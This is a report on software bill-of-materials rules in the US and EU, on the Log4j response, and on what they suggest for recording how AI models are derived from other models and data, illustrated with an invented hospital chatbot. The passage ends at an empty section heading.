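# What software bill-of-materials mandates teach about documenting AI model lineage

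## Software bills of materials and the lineage of AI models

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts and sub-assemblies. Software producers build on code that other people wrote, much of it free and open source, so a flaw in one small library can affect thousands of products whose owners have never heard of that library. Since 2021, governments have promoted and sometimes required SBOMs, mainly so that users can find vulnerable components quickly.

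Regulators and buyers now want similar records for AI models, showing which data a developer used for training and which earlier models the developer started from. SBOMs are an obvious precedent, but their value as a guide depends on whether they worked for software and on how closely a trained model resembles a program made of parts.

### What an SBOM contains

The 2021 US executive order that brought SBOMs into federal purchasing defined an SBOM as a "formal record" of components and their supply-chain relationships. *Software Security in Supply Chains*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, compares it to the ingredients label on food. The most recent official description, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies, and has 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: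 its name, version, producer, licence, at least one identifier, its dependency relationships, a hash (a short value, computed from a file, that changes if the file changes), and the method used to produce the hash. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, its date and the tool that generated it.

Here is a small SBOM for an invented product, a chat program that a supplier sells to hospitals. It leaves out producers, licences and hashes.

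| Component | Version | Identifier | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ward-chat (the product) | 2.3.0 | pkg:generic/ward-chat@2.3.0 | pagehost, modelrun |
| pagehost (serves the web page) | 4.1.2 | pkg:pypi/pagehost@4.1.2 | formread |
| formread (reads what users type) | 1.8.0 | pkg:pypi/formread@1.8.0 | nothing further |
| modelrun (runs a language model) | 0.9.4 | pkg:pypi/modelrun@0.9.4 | unpackit |
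| unpackit (opens compressed files) | 3.0.1 | pkg:pypi/unpackit@3.0.1 | nothing further |

The identifiers are package URLs (PURLs). Each gives the place of publication (here mostly PyPI, the public index of Python packages), then the name and version, in a form that a program can look up in a vulnerability database. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is another naming scheme for the same purpose. The last column turns the list into a graph. The supplier's engineers chose pagehost and modelrun, but they may never have thought about unpackit, a transitive dependency, which is in the product only because modelrun needs it.

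Two file formats dominate. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project that initially focused on software licences. CycloneDX originated in 2017 at OWASP, a community of software security specialists, and *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (Xia, Bi and colleagues, 2023) describes security as its primary concern. The same five rows fit either format. In CycloneDX they become five component entries plus a separate section for the dependency links, and in SPDX five packages joined by explicit relationships. Both formats now cover more than software. SPDX's *Overview* lists AI models and datasets among the subjects of version 3.0, which is still a draft as an international standard. CycloneDX 1.7 also covers machine learning models, and became a formal standard with Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025).

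### The intended lookup

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in unpackit. The flaw receives a CVE, a public identifier for one known software vulnerability, and a database entry lists every version before 3.0.2 as affected. A hospital's security team keeps the SBOMs of all the products it runs. Its software searches them for unpackit's identifier, compares version numbers, and finds ward-chat and perhaps an X-ray viewer from a different supplier. The dependency links show that the flawed library came into ward-chat with modelrun, so the team knows it probably has to wait for ward-chat's supplier to ship a new version.

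A match does not prove that the hospital is in danger. Perhaps ward-chat uses unpackit only once, on a file that the supplier packed itself, and no attacker can reach the faulty code. The supplier can report this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a known vulnerability affects a product. The team can use both documents to decide whether to install an update, disconnect the product temporarily, or move on to something more urgent.

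According to CISA, the holder of an SBOM should also be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect a product if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component. One missing row therefore gives false reassurance, which may be worse than having no SBOM. A practitioner told Xia and colleagues that the benefit is knowing immediately whether a reported vulnerability affects you, "if the SBOM is accurate". NIST warns that agencies buying software will probably see no improvement in how they manage supply-chain risk if they cannot take in the data, analyse it and act on it. CISA asserts that searching SBOMs shortens response times significantly. The natural test of that claim is the 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j.

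### How developers make models from other models

The SBOM above has a row for the program that runs a language model but no row for the model itself. A language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Training adjusts those numbers to fit a body of examples. Ritch (2026) points out in *Spanner* that most open language models are built from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gives the family tree of an IBM model that had 146 descendants on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Eighteen of them came directly from IBM's model, five through further training and thirteen through compression.

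A model's lineage is the set of earlier models, datasets and training steps that produced it. The model that a training step starts from is the base model, and the result is a derived model. There are five common ways to make a derived model from a base model.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and may change any of the model's weights. The derived model keeps most of the base model's abilities, but *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it also alters or forgets some of them.

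An adapter is a cheaper route to a similar end. The developer freezes the base weights and trains only a small set of additional numbers, which a program combines with the base weights when the model runs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a widespread version. The developer can publish the adapter as a file of its own, or add it in permanently:

W_merged = W_base + ΔW

where ΔW is the change that the adapter makes. After the addition, the published file contains only the sum.

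Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model, often with no further training. The simplest method averages them, so a weight of 0.2 in one parent model and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3. Plain averaging requires parents of the same shape, and they usually share a base model.

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer binary digits. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so the program rounds each weight. The model then takes up less space and runs on cheaper hardware, but the rounding introduces small errors. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports an error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3% from each cycle of expanding a 4-bit model, adding an adapter and compressing the result again. Ritch's measurements suggest that quantization changes the model as well as its file size. On a scale of distance between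 models that runs from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones, four-bit quantization moved a model by 0.26, while an even merge of two closely related small models lay about 0.14 from each parent.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The developer needs only the first model's answers to questions, not its weights. For this reason, several definitions of lineage leave distillation out. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights. The metadata fields in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recognise only four relations to a base model (finetune, adapter, merge and quantized). Shang and colleagues use "model lineage" even more narrowly, for fine-tuning relationships alone. These definitions are sensible for tracing weights but too narrow for tracing defects, because a model can also acquire a defect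 by training on another model's outputs.

### The hospital chatbot

A hospital buys ward-chat to answer patients' questions before and after surgery. To run inside it, the supplier has downloaded a free language model from a public site. The hospital, the product and the model are all invented, but each step in the model's history is ordinary practice. Seven parties had a hand in the chatbot before the hospital switched it on:

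- A large laboratory released the base model.
- A university group fine-tuned the base model on medical exam questions. The result is the medical model.
- A start-up wanted a model with a better bedside manner and had no transcripts to train on. It paid for access to an AI company's commercial model, the writer model, and had it write 50,000 patient dialogues.
- The start-up trained an adapter for the base model on those dialogues and added it into the weights. The result is the conversation model.
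- A hobbyist averaged the medical model and the conversation model. The result is the merged model.
- Another user quantized the merged model to four bits. The result is the compressed model, which the supplier downloaded and put into ward-chat.

As a graph, with arrows running from source to product, the lineage looks like this:

- base model + exam questions → medical model (fine-tuning)
- writer model → patient dialogues (text generation)
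- base model + patient dialogues → conversation model (adapter, and also distillation from the writer model)
- medical model + conversation model → merged model (merging)
- merged model → compressed model (quantization)
- compressed model + the software in the SBOM → hospital chatbot

No arrow leads back to an earlier point, so this is a directed acyclic graph. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) uses the same structure to map real models on Hugging Face. One chain there runs from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to a fine-tuned version, then to another user's quantized copy of that version. In the hospital's graph, the base model connects to the chatbot by two routes, through the medical model and through the conversation model. The writer model connects to it by only one route, which passes on none of the writer model's weights.

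That last connection is the easiest to overlook. If the writer model gave the wrong interval between painkiller doses in hundreds of dialogues, the conversation model may well have learned the error, and the chatbot may repeat it to patients. A reviewer could at least find such an error by reading the dialogues. There is some evidence that models can also pass on traits that no reader would find. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model to prefer owls and had them continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process for ten generations. When asked about animals, the first models mentioned owls every time. The rate was 55.6% one generation later and still 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

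This result may not apply to the hospital, because every model in the experiment was a copy of the same base and was trained with low-rank adapters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on that kind of training, and in its experiments the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. The start-up did use an adapter, but its writer model came from a different company. The painkiller error requires neither a shared base nor low-rank adapters.

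### Separable parts and blended weights

When the supplier replaces unpackit 3.0.1 with 3.0.2, the other rows of the SBOM can stay as they are. The library is a distinct part with its own name and version, and an engineer can take it out and put a corrected one in. Nothing in the compressed model corresponds to the patient dialogues in this way. Training turned them into small changes spread over the weights, and the merge then averaged those changes with the medical model's. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) makes the general point that models, unlike conventional components, encode statistical properties of their training data. To remove the error at its source, the start-up would have to correct the dialogues and train again from the base model. Then somebody would have to redo the merge and the compression. None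 of these people has a contract with the hospital, and the hobbyist may have lost interest long ago. (An adapter that its developer publishes separately is an exception, because a user can still detach it.)

Blending also makes a match harder to interpret. An engineer who finds unpackit 3.0.1 in a product has found the flawed code itself and can check whether the product ever calls it. Tracing the chatbot back to the faulty dialogues only gives the engineer reason to suspect that it has the error, because averaging may have weakened or removed it. The engineer has to test the chatbot to find out.

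The word "dependency" also fits lineage badly. CISA defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component "is necessary for the operation of the other". The chatbot cannot run without modelrun, but it would still run if every copy of the base model were deleted. Read literally, the definition leaves out every ancestor of the compressed model. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is code that a developer copies from another project into their own. CISA wants copied code listed as a separate version with a recorded origin, because it may carry the original's flaws. A derived model is much like copied code, except that nobody can identify which parts were copied.

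The remaining difference, and probably the most awkward one for rule-makers, is that inspection reveals less about a model's lineage than about a program's components. An outsider with a scanning tool can often work out which libraries a program contains. SPDX even excludes information that inspecting a package cannot reveal, although version 3.0 has room for a model's training datasets. Someone who opens the compressed model's file finds numerical weights. Comparing these with other models' weights can recover some ancestors, and *modelDNA* (2026) uses samples of weights to estimate how much each model contributed to a merge. But Ritch concedes that such a comparison cannot detect distillation alone, so it would miss the writer model. The hospital therefore depends on the start-up to record that link and pass the record on.

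The chatbot still needs an ordinary SBOM, because a flaw in unpackit threatens the hospital whichever model the supplier installs. The software that trained the models can also contain flaws, and it doesn't appear in ward-chat's own list. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the training code and the code that runs the finished model an SBOM each, with links to known CVEs, and connecting both to signed records of the datasets and weights. Proposals of this kind are called AI bills of materials, or "SBOM for AI" in official documents, meaning an SBOM that also lists models, datasets and training steps.

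## What governments required of software suppliers

The United States never required software suppliers in general to produce SBOMs. From September 2022 to January 2026, White House policy told federal agencies to obtain a formal statement from suppliers about how they developed their software, and let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM too. Makers of internet-connected medical devices, however, have had to give the US regulator an SBOM since March 2023. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require most manufacturers of software and connected hardware to produce one.

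### Executive Order 14028

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. Section 4, as the Federal Register (2021) printed it, deals with the software that the federal government uses. It placed no duty on suppliers directly and instead gave officials a chain of tasks:

- NIST would issue guidance on secure practices. The order listed ten subjects for it, including giving the purchaser an SBOM for each product (or publishing one) and attesting to secure development practices.
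- The Department of Commerce would publish minimum elements for an SBOM within 60 days.
- The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would take "appropriate steps" to make agencies follow NIST's guidance when they bought software.
- The Department of Homeland Security would propose contract language within a year, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would amend those rules as it saw fit. After a final rule, agencies would remove products that fell short from several kinds of standing contract.

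These steps could have created a general SBOM mandate, since the guidance was to cover SBOMs and agencies had to follow it. But OMB could decide how strictly to require each practice, and suppliers could lose contracts only under a purchasing rule that nobody had yet written. OMB required the attestation and left the SBOM optional.

### The attestation that agencies had to collect

OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (memorandum M-22-18) took effect on 14 September 2022. It covered operating systems, applications, cloud services and the software inside devices. Agencies could use such software only if its producer attested to following the secure development practices NIST had described. The rule applied to software developed after the memorandum took effect, and to older software once it received a major new version.

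Suppose that the hospital buying ward-chat belongs to a federal agency. The agency would have had to obtain a self-attestation from the supplier before using the program. In it, the supplier would name itself and the products covered, and state that it followed the practices listed on a standard government form. One statement could cover a whole company or product line. The practices include auditing access to the systems on which engineers build the software and keeping records of where code came from. An official who read the statement would learn that the supplier kept such records, but not that ward-chat contains unpackit.

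A supplier that could not attest to every practice could instead name the ones it did not follow, explain what it did to limit the risk, and submit a plan for adopting them. For critical products, an agency could demand a third-party assessment.

The first deadlines were 11 June 2023 for critical software and 14 September 2023 for all other software. Two days before the June deadline, OMB issued memorandum M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023), which gave agencies three months for critical software and six for the rest, counted from the day OMB approved the official form. OMB approved the form on 8 March 2024, according to NASA's *Update to Jan 2023 Supplier Documentation Requirements for Software Producers*, so the new deadlines were 8 June and 8 September 2024. The full requirement was in force for only about sixteen months before OMB withdrew it.

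M-23-16 also limited the attestation requirement to the producer of the finished product, which OMB considered best placed to secure it. The makers of modelrun and unpackit therefore did not have to attest. Proprietary software that is publicly available at no charge, such as a web browser, was also exempt because its users cannot negotiate with the producer. Much of an AI model's lineage would raise the same difficulty. The laboratory, the university group and the hobbyist behind the hospital chatbot gave their models away, so ward-chat's supplier has no contract through which to demand records from them.

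The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *Executive Order 14028 Update* that M-23-16 did not directly bind the private sector. A supplier that refused to attest broke no rule, but it could lose the agency as a customer. The agency could keep using the product only if it found the supplier's explanation and plan satisfactory and asked OMB for an extension.

### The SBOM that agencies could ask for

Under M-22-18, an agency could demand an SBOM when it invited bids, depending on how critical the software was. OMB accepted SBOMs in the SPDX, CycloneDX or SWID tag format. It did not specify how many layers of dependencies to list or how often to update the list. Agencies were to consider accepting an SBOM that another agency already held, which would have spared suppliers some duplicate work. The memorandum set deadlines for software inventories and attestation letters, but none for SBOMs.

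Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on the blog Inside Government Contracts, also read the policy as leaving SBOMs to each agency's discretion. For most software, then, the "mandate" that people associate with the 2021 order only gave agencies explicit permission to ask for SBOMs, so it was not a trial of compulsory SBOMs.

### Why OMB withdrew the policy

On 23 January 2026 OMB rescinded both memoranda. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, described the processes under M-22-18 as "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said the policy had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware.

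The two-page memorandum cites no study of whether attestations improved security and no estimate of their cost. Calling the requirement "unproven" is probably still fair, but it had been fully in force for only sixteen months, which was little time to find out whether it worked.

SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, however, "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome", because a supplier only had to state that it followed the practices, not compile a document proving it. Its main complaint had been that the form covered too few of NIST's recommended practices. It also argued that the common form saved effort, since one attestation served the whole government. If every agency now writes its own requirements, suppliers will have to prepare a separate package for each. Mayer Brown, in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, likewise advises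 contractors that they will have to monitor each agency separately.

SAFECode's argument is strongest for large, well-organised suppliers. It observes that a company with a mature security programme will almost certainly meet the requirements already, but a small company without one may have found the form much harder to sign. The argument also covers only attestations, not the cost of producing an SBOM.

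The rescission changed little for SBOMs. Agencies may still require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, OMB advises agencies to ask for an SBOM of the runtime production environment, meaning the software that is running when customers use the service. OMB also offers CISA's 2025 draft of the minimum elements as an optional reference. The executive order is still in place. A January 2025 order had built on it (Federal Register, 2025), but Inside Government Contracts reports that the Trump administration removed the later order's plans to develop the attestation system and kept the 2021 framework. M-26-05 then ended the duty to collect attestations.

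### Medical devices

Congress was firmer with medical devices. In December 2022 it added section 524B, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, to the main US law on food, drugs and devices. The section covers anyone who applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. Applicants must provide an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, and make updates and patches available.

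If the X-ray viewer from the earlier example is a cyber device, its maker has to list unpackit in the SBOM it sends the FDA, at least on a natural reading of the law. Section 524B does not give the hospital a right to see that SBOM, and it does not specify a file format or a required depth. An FDA official told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, that many comments on the agency's draft guidance concerned the SBOM section and that manufacturers were keen to know what format to use.

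The requirement took effect on 29 March 2023, but the FDA (2023) announced that until 1 October it would generally not refuse an application solely because the new cybersecurity information was missing, and would work with the applicant instead. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, most makers seeking clearance through the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market, must now use an electronic form. If the form's cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments, the FDA puts the application on a technical screening hold. This is a serious sanction for a company waiting to sell a product, and it takes effect before any hospital is exposed to the device.

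The FDA has less leverage over the SBOM after reviewing a device. In its guidance on premarket submissions, the FDA warns that failing to meet the requirements on secure processes and patches in section 524B(b)(2) is a prohibited act, but the SBOM requirement is in (b)(3). Section 524B also does not separately require makers to send a new SBOM each time the software changes. A maker has to comply again only when a change to the device requires another FDA review. Between reviews, the version of unpackit in the hospital's X-ray viewer may no longer match the version listed in the SBOM on file.

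The FDA may be preparing to check software bills of materials automatically. A privacy assessment for its *CDRH Software Bill of Materials Completeness and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025) listed the tool as in its initiation phase.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union chose a general law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847). It covers "products with digital elements", which include most commercial software and most hardware that connects to a network. It excludes medical devices because they have their own EU regulation, so the X-ray viewer would be subject to the American SBOM requirement but not the European one. People who publish free software outside any commercial activity are also exempt.

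Each manufacturer must identify and document its product's components and draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the product uses directly. For ward-chat, those are pagehost and modelrun. A supplier could leave out formread and unpackit and still meet the minimum, but then nobody could find the flaw in unpackit by searching the SBOM.

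As CISA notes in its survey of national rules, the European SBOM is part of the technical documentation, the file a manufacturer assembles to show that its product complies with the law. The manufacturer must update this file, where appropriate, for at least as long as it supports the product. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can obtain the SBOM by a reasoned request when they need it to check compliance. The manufacturer does not have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers, but if it chooses to share it with users, it must tell them where to find it.

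A hospital in Europe may therefore never see ward-chat's SBOM. The law instead protects it by requiring the manufacturer to watch for vulnerabilities in its product and components and fix them without delay. This is reasonable when the manufacturer is competent and still in business, but it does little for a hospital that wants to check for itself on the day a flaw becomes public.

Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The product requirements, including the SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027. For the fifteen months in between, manufacturers must report attacks on their products but have no duty under the Act to list what the products contain. After that, manufacturers that breach the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million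 or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can order a product off the market.

Because this duty has not yet begun, nobody can say what effect it has had.

### The minimum elements in 2021 and 2026

Neither section 524B nor the Cyber Resilience Act describes the contents of an SBOM in much detail, although the European Commission can specify a format and contents later. The most detailed shared description is the list of minimum elements. The Department of Commerce published the first version, *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in 2021, and CISA and its partners replaced it on 29 July 2026. Both versions are guidance and state that they create no new requirements.

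The 2021 version had seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the SBOM, and timestamp. The 2026 version keeps these with some changes of wording and adds ten. Three of the additions describe each component (its hash, the hash method and its licence), and the other seven describe the SBOM itself:

- the author's digital signature
- the name and version of the file format
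- the name and version of the tool that generated the SBOM
- the SBOM's own version number
- the "generation context", meaning the stage of development at which the author made the list

The last of these can affect an SBOM's contents. The Department of Commerce explained in 2021 that the program that turns source code into a finished product may include a slightly different version of a component than engineers would expect from the source code. An SBOM made from ward-chat's source code might therefore list unpackit 3.0.1 when the product contains 3.0.2.

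The 2021 list of recommended extras included hashes, licences and the stage of generation. It also included a relationship called "derivation" or "descendancy", for a component that resembles a known component but has been modified. This item, which was left out of the 2026 minimum, is the closest on the list to what a record of model lineage needs. The conversation model is a modified version of the base model, and an author who follows only the 2026 minimum has no dedicated field for recording that.

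The rule on depth changed more. In 2021 an SBOM was supposed to list every transitive dependency, but the minimum was the top-level components, with enough detail for a reader to trace the rest. The Department of Commerce accepted this because suppliers often could not get information from their own suppliers. It also acknowledged that some uses, such as proving that a component is absent from a network, need a complete or nearly complete dependency graph. The 2026 version replaces "depth" with "coverage". An SBOM should now include all the software's components, including transitive dependencies, and if a product contains two copies of a component such as unpackit with different details, the author should list both. CISA adds that there is "no minimum depth", which apparently means that an author may not stop at any level. It attributes the stricter rule to better tools.

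The same passage allows authors to leave out files that are not code, and a model's weights are arguably such a file. But the document elsewhere counts AI systems among the possible components of a product, so omitting the model would fit the wording of this passage while going against the general sense of the rest. CISA adds no fields for AI here and refers readers to separate guidance that the G7 countries published in May 2026.

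A third change is that authors should now state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. Under the 2021 version, they only had to mark where the list of dependencies was incomplete, and readers were to assume it was incomplete unless the author said otherwise. Authors should also have a process for answering questions about security information they have removed, and a recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if it withholds essential data.

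This distinction between unknown and withheld information would be useful for AI models, perhaps more than any of the new fields. The hobbyist who merged two models may not know where the patient dialogues came from. The start-up knows that it bought them from the writer model's owner, but may prefer not to tell competitors. In the first case, a hospital might look for the answer further up the chain. In the second, it could ask the start-up or choose another product.

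The 2026 version also allows less room for error. In 2021 the Department of Commerce asked recipients to tolerate occasional honest mistakes while the practice was new. CISA now says recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate", though it gives no error rates, and that they may count errors against a supplier when assessing risk. Both versions call for a new SBOM with every new release and a revised one when the author finds a mistake.

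### The requirements compared

| Regime | Who has the duty | Who receives the record | Required depth | Updates | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US attestation, M-22-18 and M-23-16 (rescinded January 2026) | Agencies must collect; the producer of the finished product attests | The purchasing agency | None; the statement lists no components | At renewal and for each major version | The agency stops using the product, unless it accepts a plan and seeks an extension |
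| US SBOM under M-22-18 (rescinded January 2026) | The supplier, if the agency asks | The purchasing agency | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on the terms of the bid |
| US SBOM under M-26-05 (since January 2026) | The supplier, if the contract includes the term | The purchasing agency, on request | Depends on the contract | The SBOM must be current | Depends on the contract |
| Section 524B, US medical devices (since March 2023) | The applicant for a cyber device | The FDA | Not specified | With each new premarket submission | Hold on an incomplete 510(k) application |
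| EU Cyber Resilience Act (SBOM duty from December 2027) | The manufacturer | Authorities, on reasoned request | Top-level dependencies at least | Technical file kept current, where appropriate, during the support period | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover; withdrawal from the market |
| 2021 minimum elements (guidance) | Nobody, unless a contract or rule adopts them | Those who need the SBOM | Top-level dependencies at least | Every new release, and corrections | None |
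| 2026 minimum elements (guidance) | Nobody, unless a contract or rule adopts them | Those who need the SBOM | All components, including transitive dependencies | Every new release, and corrections | None |

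## Whether SBOMs sped up the response to vulnerabilities

An accurate SBOM ought to shorten one part of the response to a new vulnerability, but hardly anyone has measured whether it does. A US government panel that reviewed the Log4j flaw of December 2021 heard from nobody who had used an SBOM to find the flawed code. The closest thing to a controlled comparison since then concerns a related scanning tool, and the researchers counted vulnerabilities instead of measuring response times.

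### Five steps from flaw to fix

When a flaw in unpackit becomes public, the hospital has to learn of it, find out which of its products contain unpackit, judge how dangerous the flaw is in each of them, obtain a corrected version from each supplier, and install it. If the hospital takes these steps one after another, the total response time is

T = learn + find + judge + obtain + install

An SBOM mainly shortens the "find" step. In the three invented cases below, measured in days, an SBOM cuts the search to one day and changes nothing else.

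| | Ordinary flaw | Slow supplier | Deeply buried library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find, without an SBOM | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Judge | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Obtain | 20 | 180 | 5 |
| Install | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total without an SBOM | 40 | 200 | 45 |
| Total with an SBOM | 31 | 191 | 16 |
| Reduction | 23% | 5% | 64% |

The SBOM saves nine days with both the ordinary flaw and the slow supplier, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in the second case, where the hospital waits six months for a fix. With the buried library, suppliers have fixes ready within days, so the search takes up most of the response time. An SBOM's effect on the total response time therefore depends on how long the search took without one.

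The sum simplifies real responses. The hospital can protect itself before a fix exists, for example by disconnecting ward-chat as soon as it has judged the risk. With the slow supplier, it could do that after 4 days instead of 13, which may matter more to patients than the date of the final update. The supplier also has to discover that modelrun brought unpackit into its product, so having its own SBOM may shorten the wait for a fix. But harmless matches lengthen the "judge" step, and Zhou and Dacier (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, measured a false-alarm rate of 92.0% in one case study.

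### The Log4j flaw

Log4j is free code that Java programs use to record their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 the Log4j team accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up data elsewhere while writing a log entry. An attacker who got a program to log specially written text could make Log4j fetch and run code from the attacker's server.

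The fullest account of what followed is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board was a panel of senior officials and private-sector specialists, set up under the same 2021 executive order that promoted SBOMs. It gives this timeline:

- **24 November 2021:** A security engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported the flaw privately to Apache.
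- **1 December:** Someone began trying out the flaw, in the earliest known exploitation. The company that observed this thought it looked like a test of the engineer's own demonstration.
- **5–6 December:** Apache added a fix to its public source code and prepared a trial release, without yet issuing a warning.
- **9 December:** The engineer told Apache that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Reports of attacks appeared on Twitter.
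- **10 December:** Apache released a corrected version, 2.15.0, and published the CVE. The US vulnerability database gave it the maximum severity score of 10.
- **13 December:** CISA opened a public list of affected products.
- **17 December:** CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks.
- **By 28 December:** Researchers had found three more flaws in Log4j 2, and the recommended version had moved from 2.15.0 to 2.17.1.

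Most defenders learned of the flaw quickly. Many people told the Board they first heard of it on social media, and one company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable systems less than two hours after publication. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. Apache had a fix on the first day.

Finding Log4j was much harder. Apache did not know who used its code, and Log4j was often several layers down inside other software, where common scanning methods could miss it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Review*, a short summary of the findings, notes that many companies could not quickly find their vulnerable code. Log4j was like the buried library in the table in these ways, so it was about as good a case for SBOMs as anyone could expect. CISA's public list, which outside researchers helped to fill in, substituted for information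 that SBOMs should have supplied.

The later steps were slow as well. Organisations that had bought products containing Log4j had to wait for the vendors to update them. While they waited, some deleted the faulty file by hand, blocked suspicious traffic or took machines off the network. Each time a new version of Log4j came out, organisations had to decide again what to install. The Board concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

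One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, or more than sixteen person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. That figure covers the whole response, including assessment and repair, although people sometimes cite such figures as the time lost by not having SBOMs. The Board does not say how many of the hours went into the search, so we can't tell from its report how many an SBOM would have saved.

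### How organisations found Log4j

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the organisations that coped best understood where they used Log4j. They also had technical staff and established procedures for tracking their systems, assessing new information and getting the whole organisation to act. Few could do all this at the speed required. Israel's national cyber agency says it closed the vulnerability relatively quickly. It combined scans, data from internet providers and a detailed database of how its systems were configured, and it credited its success to having the right people and resources in place.

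Other organisations used commercial scanners, scripts they wrote themselves, and manual probing by in-house security testers. The Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and "none reported having leveraged them to identify vulnerable deployments of Log4j".

This finding covers only SBOM users, whom the Board heard from through their representatives, and the Board does not say how many there were. FedScoop's *DHS board* reported it more broadly, saying that none of the nearly 80 organisations the Board canvassed had used software inventories to find Log4j. Most of the 80 may never have had an SBOM to search. The Board also had only 90 days and did not reach some sectors, including medical devices. The finding is still striking, because people who speak for SBOM users had a strong reason to mention any success.

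An organisation without an SBOM can still scan its machines, so an SBOM makes a difference only if it is faster or more complete than a scan. The alternative is weaker for AI models. The hospital has no comparable scan to show whether any of its models descends from the faulty patient dialogues, because comparing weights cannot detect descent through distillation alone. A good lineage record could therefore save more search time than an SBOM does. Testing and retraining after the search would probably also take longer than the equivalent steps for software.

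### Whether Log4j came too early for a fair test

Defenders of SBOMs can reply that hardly anyone had them in December 2021. The US government had published its first minimum elements for SBOMs only five months earlier, on 12 July, and an SBOM could meet them while leaving out a copy of Log4j below the top level of dependencies. Adoption remained low afterwards. *Software Bill of Materials Adoption* (Nocera, Romano and colleagues, 2023) reports finding 186 public GitHub repositories that used the tools of the two main SBOM formats, although the number was rising.

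Low adoption explains why most organisations did not search SBOMs, but the Board's finding was about organisations that already used them. A better explanation for that group is that SBOMs were hard to search at the time. The Board mentions inconsistent descriptions of the same fields, missing version information and a lack of automation among recipients. Without version numbers, a security team cannot tell a vulnerable copy of Log4j from a patched one.

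So the reply is partly fair. Log4j shows that having SBOMs in 2021 was not enough, but it does not settle how much a complete, searchable SBOM would help in 2026, and it is not evidence in favour of SBOMs. The Board still recommended that developers produce SBOMs and ship them with their software, because it found the idea promising and expected the tools to improve.

A later study gives some idea of what better tools can do. In *Measuring Enterprise Software Supply Chain Security using Public Repositories*, Kashchuk and Moore (2025) downloaded all 34,368 public code repositories of 275 large companies. They used one free tool to generate an SBOM for each repository and another to check the components against vulnerability databases. They found the Log4j flaw in 151 repositories belonging to 43 companies, almost four years after Apache fixed it.

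This shows that two researchers could search a large body of code in a way that apparently no SBOM user managed in 2021, but not that the companies would have responded faster with SBOMs. Kashchuk and Moore made the SBOMs themselves, so they could not compare companies that had SBOMs with companies that didn't. Some of the repositories may also be old demonstrations that nobody runs. The companies could have used the same free tools on their own code, which suggests that for many of them the obstacle was not the lack of a component list.

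### CISA's claim about response time

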